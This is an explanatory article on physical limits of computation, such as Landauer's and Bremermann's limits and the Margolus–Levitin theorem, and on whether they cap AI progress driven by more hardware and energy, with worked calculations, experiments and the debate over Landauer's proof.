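# Physical limits of computation as ceilings on AI growth driven by more hardware and energy

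## What a physical limit on computation limits

A physical limit on computation is a bound that the laws of physics, rather than current engineering, place on how much computing a given amount of energy or matter can do. Two of the best-known date from the early 1960s. Landauer's limit is the least heat a machine must release for each bit of information it erases. Bremermann's limit is the greatest rate at which a kilogram of matter can process information. Neither depends on the machine's design, and every computer in use today is far from reaching either.

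These limits come up in debates about artificial intelligence because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain helps produce the next. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, points out that progress goes to infinity in simplified models of this process. Real growth has to level off somewhere, and physics is an obvious place to look for the reason. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) calls it "indisputable" that ultimate physical limits to computation exist. That claim is safe, but it doesn't establish how high the limits are or which hardware they apply to, and any claim that physics will stop AI depends on both.

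### Bits, operations and FLOPs

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1. A computer stores bits physically, for example as the voltage on a wire, and computes by changing them. Each change is a logic operation. The physicist Seth Lloyd lists the usual ones in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. NOT flips a bit. AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. ERASE sets a bit to 0, whatever its value.

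An operation is logically irreversible if its outputs do not determine its inputs. ERASE is irreversible because it always outputs 0, whatever the input was. AND is also irreversible, since an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. NOT is reversible because its input is always the opposite of its output. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that every logically irreversible operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. NOT has no such minimum in principle, so some engineers hope for reversible computing, which uses only steps that a machine can undo.

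AI developers usually count FLOPs rather than bits. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines the term as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs performed each second, and FLOP per joule is the number performed for each joule of energy.

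The amount of computation in a FLOP depends on how many bits the computer uses for each number. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum efficiency of chips built with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. Its central estimate is about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers and 2.9 × 10¹⁴ with 16-bit numbers. It derives the second figure from the first by assuming that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. A ceiling given in FLOPs without the number of bits could therefore be off by a factor of about 16.

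### Energy, power and temperature

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and it is measured in watts, or joules per second. A machine that draws one kilowatt uses 1,000 joules every second and 3.6 million joules in an hour. Operators describe the size of a data centre by its power, in megawatts (millions of watts).

Landauer's limit depends on temperature because the parts of any warm object move at random, and the energy of that motion rises with temperature. The Boltzmann constant, k, converts temperature into energy. IUPAC, which standardises chemical terms, gives its value as 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joule per kelvin in its *Boltzmann constant* entry. The limit is kT ln 2 per erased bit, where T is the temperature in kelvin, measured from absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin (about 27 °C, a warm room), the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joule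 per erased bit.

Numbers of this size are easier to compare by their exponents. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a gap of six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

### A limit per unit, times a budget

Landauer's limit is a minimum energy per bit erased, which allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule at 300 kelvin (Forethought rounds this to 3 × 10²⁰). Bremermann's limit is also an amount per unit, in this case of mass. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), Hans-Joachim Bremermann conjectured that no system, artificial or living, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. The modern value, without his generous rounding, is about 1.36 × 10⁴⁷.

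A ratio of this sort cannot cap anything by itself, just as a car's fuel consumption does not fix how far the car will go. To get a ceiling, one has to multiply the limit per unit by a budget: the amount of energy, power, mass or surface area that the system has to compute with. For a one-kilowatt machine at 300 kelvin, the calculation is a single division:

1,000 joules per second ÷ (2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule per bit) ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second

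That machine can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²³ bits a second, even if all the energy it draws goes into erasing them. No real machine comes close. Landauer wrote that the minimum was many orders of magnitude below the heat from any practically conceivable device, and Lloyd warned that there is no guarantee that engineers will ever reach the limits he calculated. It is therefore a mistake to read such a ceiling as a forecast of what machines will achieve.

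The maximum rate of erasure is proportional to power, so two kilowatts allow twice as many erasures per second as one. Lowering the temperature from 300 to 150 kelvin halves the minimum heat per erasure, so the same power allows twice as many erasures, before counting the electricity needed for refrigeration.

If the machine weighs ten kilograms, Bremermann's limit gives a ceiling of 1.36 × 10⁵¹ bits per second, more than 27 orders of magnitude above the ceiling from heat. Heat is therefore the tighter constraint for ordinary hardware that erases bits as it works. The comparison is rough, though, because Landauer's limit applies to bits that the machine erases, while Bremermann's applies to every bit that passes along a channel inside the machine, such as between memory and processor.

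The word "energy" also means different things in different limits. In Landauer's limit, it is the energy that leaves the machine as heat. In Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits, it is the energy the machine contains, including the energy equivalent of its mass, which is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules for one kilogram. Lloyd pointed out that a conventional computer keeps nearly all of this energy in the mass of its particles, leaving only an infinitesimal fraction for logic. Bremermann's figure also assumes a self-contained system whose mass includes its power supply, so the mass of a computer that draws power from the grid should include some share of the power station. A limit quoted "per joule" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says whether the machine dissipates those joules or contains them.

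### Rate and total

A physical limit can cap how fast a system computes or how much it computes in total, and a cap on one need not cap the other. Landauer's limit caps the rate of erasure when power is fixed, as in the calculation above, and the total number of erasures when energy is fixed. For example, a battery that holds one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, allows at most about 1.3 × 10²⁷ erasures at 300 kelvin. This maximum is the same whether the machine uses the energy in an hour or a year, because Landauer's minimum heat per erasure does not depend on the speed of the process.

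Bremermann's limit is a rate, so turning it into a total requires a length of time. Bremermann calculated a total by treating the whole Earth as a computer. With a mass of just under 6 × 10²⁷ grams, it could process about 10⁷⁵ bits per second, or roughly 10⁹³ bits over at most ten billion years. He compared this with an estimate by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that chess allows about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. No computer of the Earth's size and age could therefore have examined them all.

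Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not overcome the difficulties of the day in pattern recognition and theorem proving. He was right about exhaustive search. But computers later learned to recognise images using methods that never list all the possible images, which his bound did not rule out. A cap on total computation rules out any method that needs more computation than the cap allows, but it makes a problem unsolvable only if every method does.

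In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd extended the calculation from his paper about the one-kilogram computer to all the matter within view. He estimated that this matter can have performed no more than about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since the big bang. By his deliberately high estimate, all man-made computers together had performed at most about 10³¹ operations in the preceding two years. The total for the universe grows with the square of its age because more matter comes into view as time passes, while the limit per unit of energy stays the same. This bears on AI because total computation can likewise grow under a fixed limit per unit of energy if more energy is used.

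### One machine, one facility, everything obtainable

For AI, the budget can mean the machine a system runs on now, the whole facility that houses it, or everything the system and its owners could acquire. These budgets differ enough to change the answer to almost any question about limits.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

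The largest energy budget has no single correct value. Ho and colleagues used the world's energy consumption in 2021, which they put at 5 × 10²⁰ joules, as the most that a year-long training run (the calculation that sets a model's internal parameters) could conceivably use. The table applies Landauer's limit at 300 kelvin to each budget.

| Budget | Power | Most bits erased per second | Most bits erased in a year |
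|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 1 kilowatt | 3.5 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10³¹ |
| One facility (New Carlisle, November 2026) | 1,037 megawatts | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 × 10³⁷ |
| World energy use (Ho and colleagues' figure for 2021) | about 16 million megawatts | 5.5 × 10³³ | 1.7 × 10⁴¹ |

The physics is the same in every row, but the ceiling rises by ten orders of magnitude from top to bottom. It would rise further if energy use grew beyond today's world total. Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could capture some 3,000 times as much energy as the economy does now, and that capturing all the Sun's output would add a further factor of a billion.

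Ho and colleagues did the same multiplication with their much lower limit for CMOS chips, 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, a year of world energy use gives around 10³⁵ FLOP, which they put at roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They argued that energy alone would not rule out training runs far larger than those of the time, but did not suggest that anyone could afford a run of 10³⁵ FLOP.

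### Does a ceiling for fixed hardware still matter?

If physics limits a data centre to a certain number of operations per second, that limit still holds after the owner builds a second one, but it no longer caps the owner's total computation. Any argument that physics will halt the growth of AI therefore depends mainly on whether the resource budget in its calculation is really fixed.

Some models include the cap. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), for example, sets an upper bound on compute that depends on schedules for making and deploying chips, and uses Landauer's limit as the minimum energy per bit. The bound can change over time, which is appropriate because real compute budgets are changing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of about tenfold every two years.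 Part of the gain comes from better chips and part from more of them, so power need not have grown as fast. Which site counts as the largest also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first by computing capacity, although New Carlisle draws more power.

A system that can pay for more hardware still has to wait for it, so over a short enough period the compute available to it is close to fixed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this argument to the period between artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the level of a capable person across most tasks, and superintelligence, far above that level. Power, cooling and construction may hold a system back well before any fundamental limit does, even if its software keeps improving. The paper's illustration assumes that this step needs a hundred times more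 compute and that the available compute grows at 0.25 per year. If that growth is exponential, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years. If compute instead doubled every seven months, as it does at the largest single sites, it would take about four. Neither figure is a forecast, and the largest sites are a poor proxy for all the world's hardware, but the difference shows how strongly the delay depends on how fast compute can grow. Constraints of this kind delay growth but don't set the level at which it ends, and people arguing from physics often confuse the two.

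Testing a claim that physics will stop AI takes several steps, in order. The first is to choose a limit: Landauer's for hardware that erases bits and gives off heat, Bremermann's for a given mass, or a tighter engineering limit such as the one for CMOS chips. The second is to specify whether the budget is for a machine, a facility or something larger. The third is to convert bits to AI operations. Forethought's rough figure is ten erased bits per FLOP for 8-bit numbers, which would put the one-kilowatt machine's ceiling at about 3.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. The last step is to compare that ceiling with what present machines do at the same power and precision. The gap between them is the room left for improvement on fixed hardware.

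The next step is to estimate how far the ceiling would rise if the system enlarged its budget as much as it plausibly could. The useful quantity for judging what the added computation would achieve is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Effective compute can rise without any change in hardware. Physical constants don't determine whether a thousandfold increase in it would make a system much more capable or only slightly more capable.

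## Calculating the least heat with Landauer's limit

Any heat-based ceiling on computing depends on the minimum heat per erased bit. A short calculation gives Landauer's value for that minimum, kT ln 2, using the physics of a gas and a one-bit memory in surroundings at a fixed temperature T.

### Merging two states into one

The simplest such memory is a box containing a single gas molecule, an idea the physicist Leo Szilard introduced in 1929. A partition divides the box in half. The box stores 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right. The box touches a heat bath, which is anything large enough to absorb heat without warming noticeably, such as the air in a room.

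To erase the bit, one has to make sure that the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. Norton (2011), in *Waiting for Landauer*, describes the standard procedure:

1. Remove the partition. The molecule now wanders through the whole box. This step takes no work.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in, then put the partition back.

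The second step takes work because the molecule keeps hitting the piston. Averaged over many collisions, a single molecule in a volume v exerts the pressure that the ideal gas law gives, kT/v. The work needed to shrink the volume from V to V/2 is the sum of this pressure over all the small reductions in volume:

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, so it is the same at the end as at the beginning. All the work therefore goes into the heat bath as heat. Heat Q entering a bath at temperature T raises the bath's entropy by Q/T, which here is k ln 2.

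Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. It equals k times the natural logarithm of that number, so doubling the number adds k ln 2. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has twice as many possible arrangements as a bit that is certainly 0. Erasing the bit therefore lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the heat bath gains exactly that amount.

This trade has to happen in any memory, not only in a box with a piston. The laws of motion for an isolated system never turn two different microscopic states into the same one, since the motion could then not be run backwards to recover the starting state, even in principle. So when a memory no longer holds the difference between having stored 0 and having stored 1, that difference must be in the surroundings, usually as slight changes in the random motion of their molecules. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's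 Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, divides a computer's physical variables into those that carry its data and those that do not. When the data variables lose entropy, the others and the environment must together gain at least as much.

In 2011, Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett showed that a memory could in theory get rid of this entropy through another conserved quantity, such as angular momentum, without using any energy. Ordinary electronics get rid of it as heat, so for them the limit applies to energy.

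At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joule, so kT ln 2 is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule per erased bit, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule.

### Which operations pay

Erasing a completely unknown bit is only one case. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, use a more general form of the limit:

least heat = kT ln 2 × (entropy of the inputs − entropy of the outputs)

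Entropy here is measured in bits. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of one bit, and a bit whose value is certain has none. The table applies the formula to four operations whose inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Operation | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) | Least heat at 300 kelvin (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASE | 1 | 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ |
| AND, keeping only the output | 2 | 0.81 | 3.41 × 10⁻²¹ |
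| NOT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying a bit onto a blank one | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND has a slightly higher minimum heat than ERASE. When its two input bits are random, its output is 0 three times out of four, so the output has an entropy of 0.81 bits and the operation destroys the other 1.19 bits of the input. If the machine kept both inputs along with the output, it would destroy nothing and there would be no minimum heat. But the inputs would fill up memory that the machine must eventually clear. Reversible computing is an attempt to clear that memory without erasing information.

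Some erasures in a program are hard to spot. If two branches later lead to the same instruction and the machine keeps no record of which one it took, two possible histories merge into one, just as they do when a machine resets a bit. Bennett (1982) put the least heat from each such merger at kT ln 2.

Before Landauer, many physicists believed that every basic act of information processing, including measuring, copying and logic, released about kT of heat. Bennett attributes this view to John von Neumann, Dennis Gabor and Léon Brillouin. In Landauer's analysis, only operations that destroy information have to release heat, so counting all the operations in a program does not give its least heat.

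The bits inside a working computer are rarely random, because the program and its input determine them. Erasing them can therefore release less heat, but only if the eraser is designed for their odds. If a bit is 0 nine times out of ten, its entropy is only 0.47 bit and the least heat for erasing it is 1.35 × 10⁻²¹ joule. An eraser designed for a fifty-fifty bit still releases the full 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule. D'Ambrosia and colleagues call the difference the mismatch cost.

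Removing the partition from the box wastes work because the molecule spreads into the empty half without pushing on anything. An operator who knew which half held the molecule could have collected work from its expansion. Ordinary memory circuits reset a bit in the same way whatever its value, so their minimum heat is kT ln 2 per bit even when the data are predictable.

### The least heat of a whole calculation

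D'Ambrosia and colleagues applied the formula to linear regression, which fits a straight line to data and is one of the simplest ways of building a model. Their line passes through the origin, so the model has only one parameter, its slope. The inputs are n data points, each a pair of 32-bit numbers, and the machine keeps only the slope. The least heat is therefore kT ln 2 times the difference between the entropy of the data and the entropy of the slope.

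A 32-bit number drawn from a bell curve has an entropy of about 26.5 bits, because the bits that set its rough size are fairly predictable. A data point (x, y) has somewhat less than twice that entropy, since x helps to predict y. If the trend in the data is as strong as the noise, each point has about 52 bits of entropy. At 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is then 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joule per point, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joule for a million points.

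The minimum heat grows almost in proportion to the number of data points, because the machine discards them all and keeps one number. About 90% of that heat comes from the precision of the numbers, so storing the data with fewer digits would lower the minimum almost in proportion to the number of digits. The result was much the same for stochastic gradient descent, which improves the slope gradually using small batches of data. AI developers train large models with similar methods.

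Adding more data also brings diminishing benefits. According to the paper's formula for exact regression, the model's average error is within 1% of the lowest possible value after about 100 points and within 0.1% after about 1,000. Going from 100 points to 1,000 therefore lowers the error by less than 1% but requires releasing about ten times as much heat in total.

By contrast, the least heat for using the finished model is close to zero, because prediction multiplies a new x by the slope, and anyone who knows the slope can divide to get x back. Rounding raises the minimum slightly, since two different inputs can round to the same output. D'Ambrosia and colleagues expect models with many parameters to have a non-negligible minimum, because their outputs do not determine their inputs.

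These figures are lower bounds. They include only the inputs and outputs, not the intermediate results that a real processor writes and overwrites, and they are calculated for hardware that adds no waste heat. The number of FLOPs in an AI calculation does not by itself determine the least heat it must release, because converting FLOPs to erased bits requires an assumption about how the processor handles intermediate results.

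### Testing the limit

Researchers needed about fifty years to measure heat this small. Antoine Bérut, Artak Arakelyan and colleagues reported the first direct test in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). They used a glass bead about two micrometres wide, floating in water, as the memory. A laser beam switched rapidly between two nearby points, creating two wells for the bead with a barrier between them. One well stood for 0 and the other for 1.

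To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to about 2 kT, pushed the bead towards one well by moving the water past it, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded motion. As they lengthened the cycle, the average heat per erasure fell and levelled off at kT ln 2. The limit applies to this average, and single runs varied widely. Some released less heat than the limit because the water molecules happened to push the bead the right way.

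An erasure that sometimes fails has a lower minimum heat, because some of the uncertainty stays in the memory. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes a test with optical tweezers (laser traps) in which the experimenters lacked full control over the trap's shape and could not erase completely. The review puts the minimum there at 0.13 to 0.49 kT. By the entropy formula, those values correspond to erasures that succeed 75% to 95% of the time. Measured heat below kT ln 2 therefore violates the limit only if the erasure was complete.

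Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer solved this problem with a virtual double well in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014). They tracked a particle in water, calculated the force that an ideal double well would exert on it, and applied that force with an electric field, many times a second. This let them choose the exact shape of the wells and make the erasure complete, and the average work approached kT ln 2 for slow cycles. In a control, they moved the particle in much the same way without merging the two states, and the work tended towards zero. This ties the work of erasure to the loss of a state rather than to the handling of the particle.

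Neither experiment resembles a computer chip. Jeongmin Hong, Jeffrey Bokor and colleagues came closer in 2016 with nanomagnets, tiny magnets that store a bit in the direction they point. They used a laser to track the magnets as a magnetic field reset them, and measured an energy loss of about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joule per bit at 300 kelvin, roughly 46% above the minimum. This figure includes the energy lost in the magnets but not in the equipment that produced the field.

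Quantum systems have obeyed the same limit in experiments so far. In 2018, Rocco Gaudenzi and colleagues erased bits stored in an array of molecular magnets at 1 kelvin. They reached the minimum heat for that temperature, 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joule per bit, while operating quickly.

*Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2025) reports a more recent quantum test, using ultracold atoms that behave collectively as a quantum system of many interacting parts. The researchers abruptly changed the system's conditions, treated one part of it as the memory and the rest as its environment, and tracked how entropy and energy moved between them. The measurements agreed with theory. The experiment tested the general relation between lost entropy and released energy but did not reset a bit, so it adds little to the case for the specific figure of kT ln 2.

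The 2025 review describes an erasure in a trap with two wells of different shapes that took less work than kT ln 2. This is consistent with the entropy argument, because the figure of kT ln 2 assumes that both states of the memory give the particle equal room. If the final state gives the particle more room than the starting state did, the particle's own entropy rises and the surroundings absorb less heat.

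### Why real erasure costs more

The experiments with beads reached the limit only in slow cycles, and the delay is not a quirk of the equipment. Karel Proesmans, Jannik Ehrich and John Bechhoefer showed in *Finite-Time Landauer Principle* (2020) that erasing a bit in a time τ takes extra work, and that this extra falls in proportion to 1/τ. The total is

heat per erasure ≈ kT ln 2 + B/τ

where B depends on the device. For example, suppose that a device releases twice the minimum when it erases a bit in one nanosecond. If it takes ten nanoseconds, the extra heat falls to 10% of the minimum. If it takes a tenth of a nanosecond, the total rises to eleven times the minimum.

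Running devices more slowly saves energy but requires more of them. A device that takes ten times as long per erasure does a tenth as many erasures per second, so the operator needs ten times as many devices to keep the same total rate. A system with a fixed supply of power can therefore get closer to Landauer's limit by using more chips and running each one more slowly, as long as the chips don't waste power between operations.

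Reliability also has a price. At 300 kelvin everything in a circuit jitters with an energy of about kT, and this can undo an operation that has just finished. Bennett, following an argument by Richard Feynman, gives the chance that a mechanism which dissipates energy E will run backwards as exp(−E/kT). To get the chance of an error down to p, the mechanism has to dissipate about kT ln(1/p):

| Chance of an error per operation | Energy needed | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
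|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 kT | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 kT | 30 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 34.5 kT | 50 |

At the last of these error rates, a processor that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would still make about one error a second. The table describes machines that dissipate energy to make each operation reliable separately. A machine that tolerated errors and corrected them later might dissipate less. Bennett wrote that the study of how much heat error correction produces appeared to be "in its infancy".

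### Why refrigeration does not help

The limit is proportional to temperature, so cooling the computer lowers it. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, the least heat per erased bit is 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joule, 75 times lower than at 300 kelvin. But if the surroundings are at 300 kelvin, a refrigerator has to pump that heat out of the computer, and the refrigerator needs power.

The second law of thermodynamics, which forbids total entropy from falling, sets the least work for this. Moving heat Q from a cold temperature T_c to a warm one T_w takes at least Q × (T_w/T_c − 1). For one erased bit, Q is kT_c ln 2, and the total energy is

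kT_c ln 2 + kT_c ln 2 × (T_w/T_c − 1) = kT_w ln 2

Cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because the refrigerator's work offsets the saving. At 4 kelvin the refrigerator must do at least 74 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes, or 2.83 × 10⁻²¹ joule per bit. Adding the heat from the erasure itself brings the total to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joule, the same as at 300 kelvin. Halving the temperature to 150 kelvin halves the heat released in the computer, but the refrigerator needs at least as much energy as this saves. Real refrigerators need more work than the minimum, so cooling a computer that already worked at Landauer's limit would make it less efficient.

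The same result follows from entropy. Each erasure must add at least k ln 2 of entropy to the room, which at 300 kelvin requires at least 300 × k ln 2 of heat. Cooling may still help present chips by reducing other losses, such as those from electrical resistance, which are much larger than Landauer's minimum. The limit does fall if the surroundings are colder.

### The dispute over the proof

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued since the 1990s that nobody has properly proved Landauer's principle. The dispute grew out of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that breaks the second law of thermodynamics by sorting molecules one at a time. Bennett argued that the demon must fail because it has to erase its records of the molecules, which produces enough entropy to offset what the sorting removed.

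John Earman and Norton replied with a dilemma in 1998, which Norton restates in *Too Good to Be True* (2026). If the argument assumes that the demon obeys the second law, it is sound but circular, and it adds nothing to that law. Otherwise, it needs a new physical principle that links information to entropy, and nobody has given independent reasons to accept one.

Bennett accepts much of this. He grants that Landauer's principle is in a sense "a straightforward consequence or restatement of the Second Law", but defends it as a way of seeing which steps of a computation must release heat. The circularity matters little for a ceiling on computing, because engineers want to know what the second law implies for memories, and a bound that follows from the law is as secure as the law itself.

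Norton's more serious claim is that the bound does not follow. In the box, the entropy came from pulling out the partition, which let the molecule expand without doing work. That shows one inefficient procedure creates k ln 2 of entropy, and Norton asks why every other procedure must create as much. He also rejects the idea that an unknown bit has extra entropy, because a molecule behind a partition is always in one half or the other, and not knowing which does not give it more room to move.

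James Ladyman and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in 2007 with an indirect proof. They imagined a machine that records which half of a box holds a molecule, then lets the molecule push a piston, which turns kT ln 2 of heat into work. The machine then erases its record, returning everything to its starting state. If the erasure released less than kT ln 2 of heat, the cycle would on average turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. The erasure must therefore release at least that much.

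Norton objects that the proof allows too much. It lets a machine detect where a molecule is and shift it from one half to the other, both without releasing heat. The machine could then check its record and, if it held a 1, shift the molecule to the 0 position, which would erase the record without releasing heat. Norton doesn't think such a machine could work, and he offers it as evidence that the allowed steps contradict the second law and so can't be used together in a proof.

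Bennett answers that this machine implicitly erases information. It follows one of two routines, depending on what it finds, and then returns to the same starting point, so its final state is the same whichever routine it ran. Ladyman and colleagues similarly argued that the machine must keep a record of which routine it ran. Norton replies that a robot could carry out the routine and reset itself afterwards, leaving no record.

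Bennett seems to have the stronger argument. The laws of motion are reversible, so if neither the memory nor the robot holds any trace of the old bit, the trace must be in the surroundings. But calculating an amount of heat from that trace requires treating uncertainty about a stored bit as real entropy, which Norton says it is not.

In the 2026 paper, Norton gives his own formula for the entropy that erasure creates. It depends on how likely each memory state is and how much room that state has. If the two states have equal room, the formula gives k ln 2 whatever the odds of 0 and 1. For a bit that is 0 nine times out of ten, this is more than the usual entropy formula gives, and it matches the total that includes the mismatch cost. Norton presents this as a failure of Landauer's principle because the result no longer depends on information alone. However, the lower bound on heat from his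 formula is never less than Landauer's.

Norton's other main objection, which would change the ceiling more, is that thermal jitter can make any step on the scale of molecules run backwards by chance, and that the only way to prevent this is to create entropy. Myrvold and Norton (2023) state in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* that a machine has to create at least k ln 20, or about 3k, of entropy to make a step 20 times more likely to finish than to slip back. This is more than four times Landauer's k ln 2, and it applies to every step, including a NOT. If Norton is right, von Neumann's old belief was close to the truth.

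The philosopher Wayne Myrvold had already answered the charge that proofs of Landauer's principle ignore fluctuations. His *Shakin' All Over* (2020) derives the limit from statistical mechanics, accounting for fluctuations and without assuming that perfectly efficient processes exist. He later published a shorter version, *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound* (2024). In their joint paper, Myrvold and Norton concluded that their results are compatible because Myrvold counts only the entropy created in the memory and its heat bath, while Norton also includes the equipment that drives the changes.

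Others still disagree about which step must produce entropy. Jeffrey Bub sided with Bennett against Earman and Norton in *Maxwell's demon and the thermodynamics of computation*, arguing that destroying information must produce a minimum amount of entropy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) attributes the entropy to measurement instead, as Brillouin did.

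Most of the disagreement over Landauer's limit points to a higher minimum heat, and therefore a lower ceiling on computation. Norton did not propose his heat-free eraser as a real machine, and his own results raise the minimum. At 300 kelvin, 3k of entropy means 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joule of heat. If every step had to release that much, a joule would cover about 8 × 10¹⁹ steps of any kind, compared with 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures under Landauer's limit.

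## Calculating the greatest speed with Bremermann's limit and Lloyd's ultimate laptop

A machine that erased nothing could in principle escape Landauer's limit, but each of its steps would still take time. Under quantum mechanics, the minimum time per step depends on the machine's energy. Bremermann's limit was an early attempt to quantify this relationship. A 1998 theorem supports a similar number with a better argument, and Lloyd used it to calculate how fast a one-kilogram computer could run.

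### From mass to bits per second

Bremermann started from the fact that a computer has to represent its data with something it can measure, such as a hole in a punched card. He called these things markers, a term from von Neumann, and considered markers that store data as amounts of energy. Suppose a machine can use energy up to some maximum and can tell two amounts apart only if they differ by at least ΔE. If the maximum is 1,000 times ΔE, a single marker has about 1,000 readable levels and stores about 10 bits. Dividing the same energy among 1,000 markers, each holding either ΔE or nothing, stores 1,000 bits. The most bits a machine can represent is therefore its maximum energy divided by ΔE.

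The maximum energy of a machine of mass m is mc², the energy equivalent of its mass. For ΔE, Bremermann used Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in the form ΔE × Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant. He took this to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time of at least h/ΔE. In a time Δt, the machine can then read at most mc²Δt/h bits, which gives a rate of

mc²/h = (8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules) ÷ (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) ≈ 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram

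Bremermann thought this limit was generous, because some of the mass would be needed for measuring and some of the processing would be needed to check for errors. He admitted that his argument did not explore every complication, so he called the result a conjecture.

Other searches besides chess would also be too large for his Earth-sized computer, which runs at about 10⁷⁵ bits per second. A grid of 100 by 100 squares, each black or white, has about 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Encryption keys are a more practical example. If testing a key took only one bit of processing, the computer could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take about 4 × 10⁷¹ years.

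Lloyd calls Bremermann's reading of the uncertainty principle a fallacy, which Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm had refuted in 1961. Quantum mechanics allows a precise measurement of energy to be made quickly. The principle instead limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs a time of at least h/4ΔE to reach a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from its initial one. Lloyd also reports the criticism that Bremermann ignored degeneracy, the fact that several distinct quantum states can have the same energy.

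Part of the result survived, since other arguments support a limit on communication proportional to energy, according to Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990) in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*. This limit matters most for short signals, because the capacity of a steady, noiseless channel grows only with the square root of its power. They left out computation because they thought nobody understood its relation to communication well enough, so a speed limit for computers needed a separate argument.

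### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

Two quantum states are orthogonal if a single measurement can always tell them apart. The 0 and 1 states of a bit are orthogonal, so flipping the bit means moving to an orthogonal state. The older result, that this takes at least h/4ΔE, depends on the spread of the energy, ΔE. But a system with a given average energy can have a very large spread, so the result sets no speed limit based on average energy alone.

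Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed this gap. They proved that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least

t ≥ h/4E = πħ/2E

to reach an orthogonal state, where ħ is h divided by 2π. They measured E from the ground state, the state of lowest energy that the system can occupy.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a mixture of energy levels, and each level n has a weight pₙ and an energy Eₙ. As time passes, each level's contribution rotates like the hand of a clock, and levels with more energy rotate faster. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is the weighted average of the hands:

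S(t) = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ)

The hands all start out pointing the same way, so S begins at 1. The states become orthogonal when the hands cancel and S reaches 0. For any x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the levels gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

where Re S and Im S are the real and imaginary parts of S. Both are zero when S is zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1, and t must be at least h/4E.

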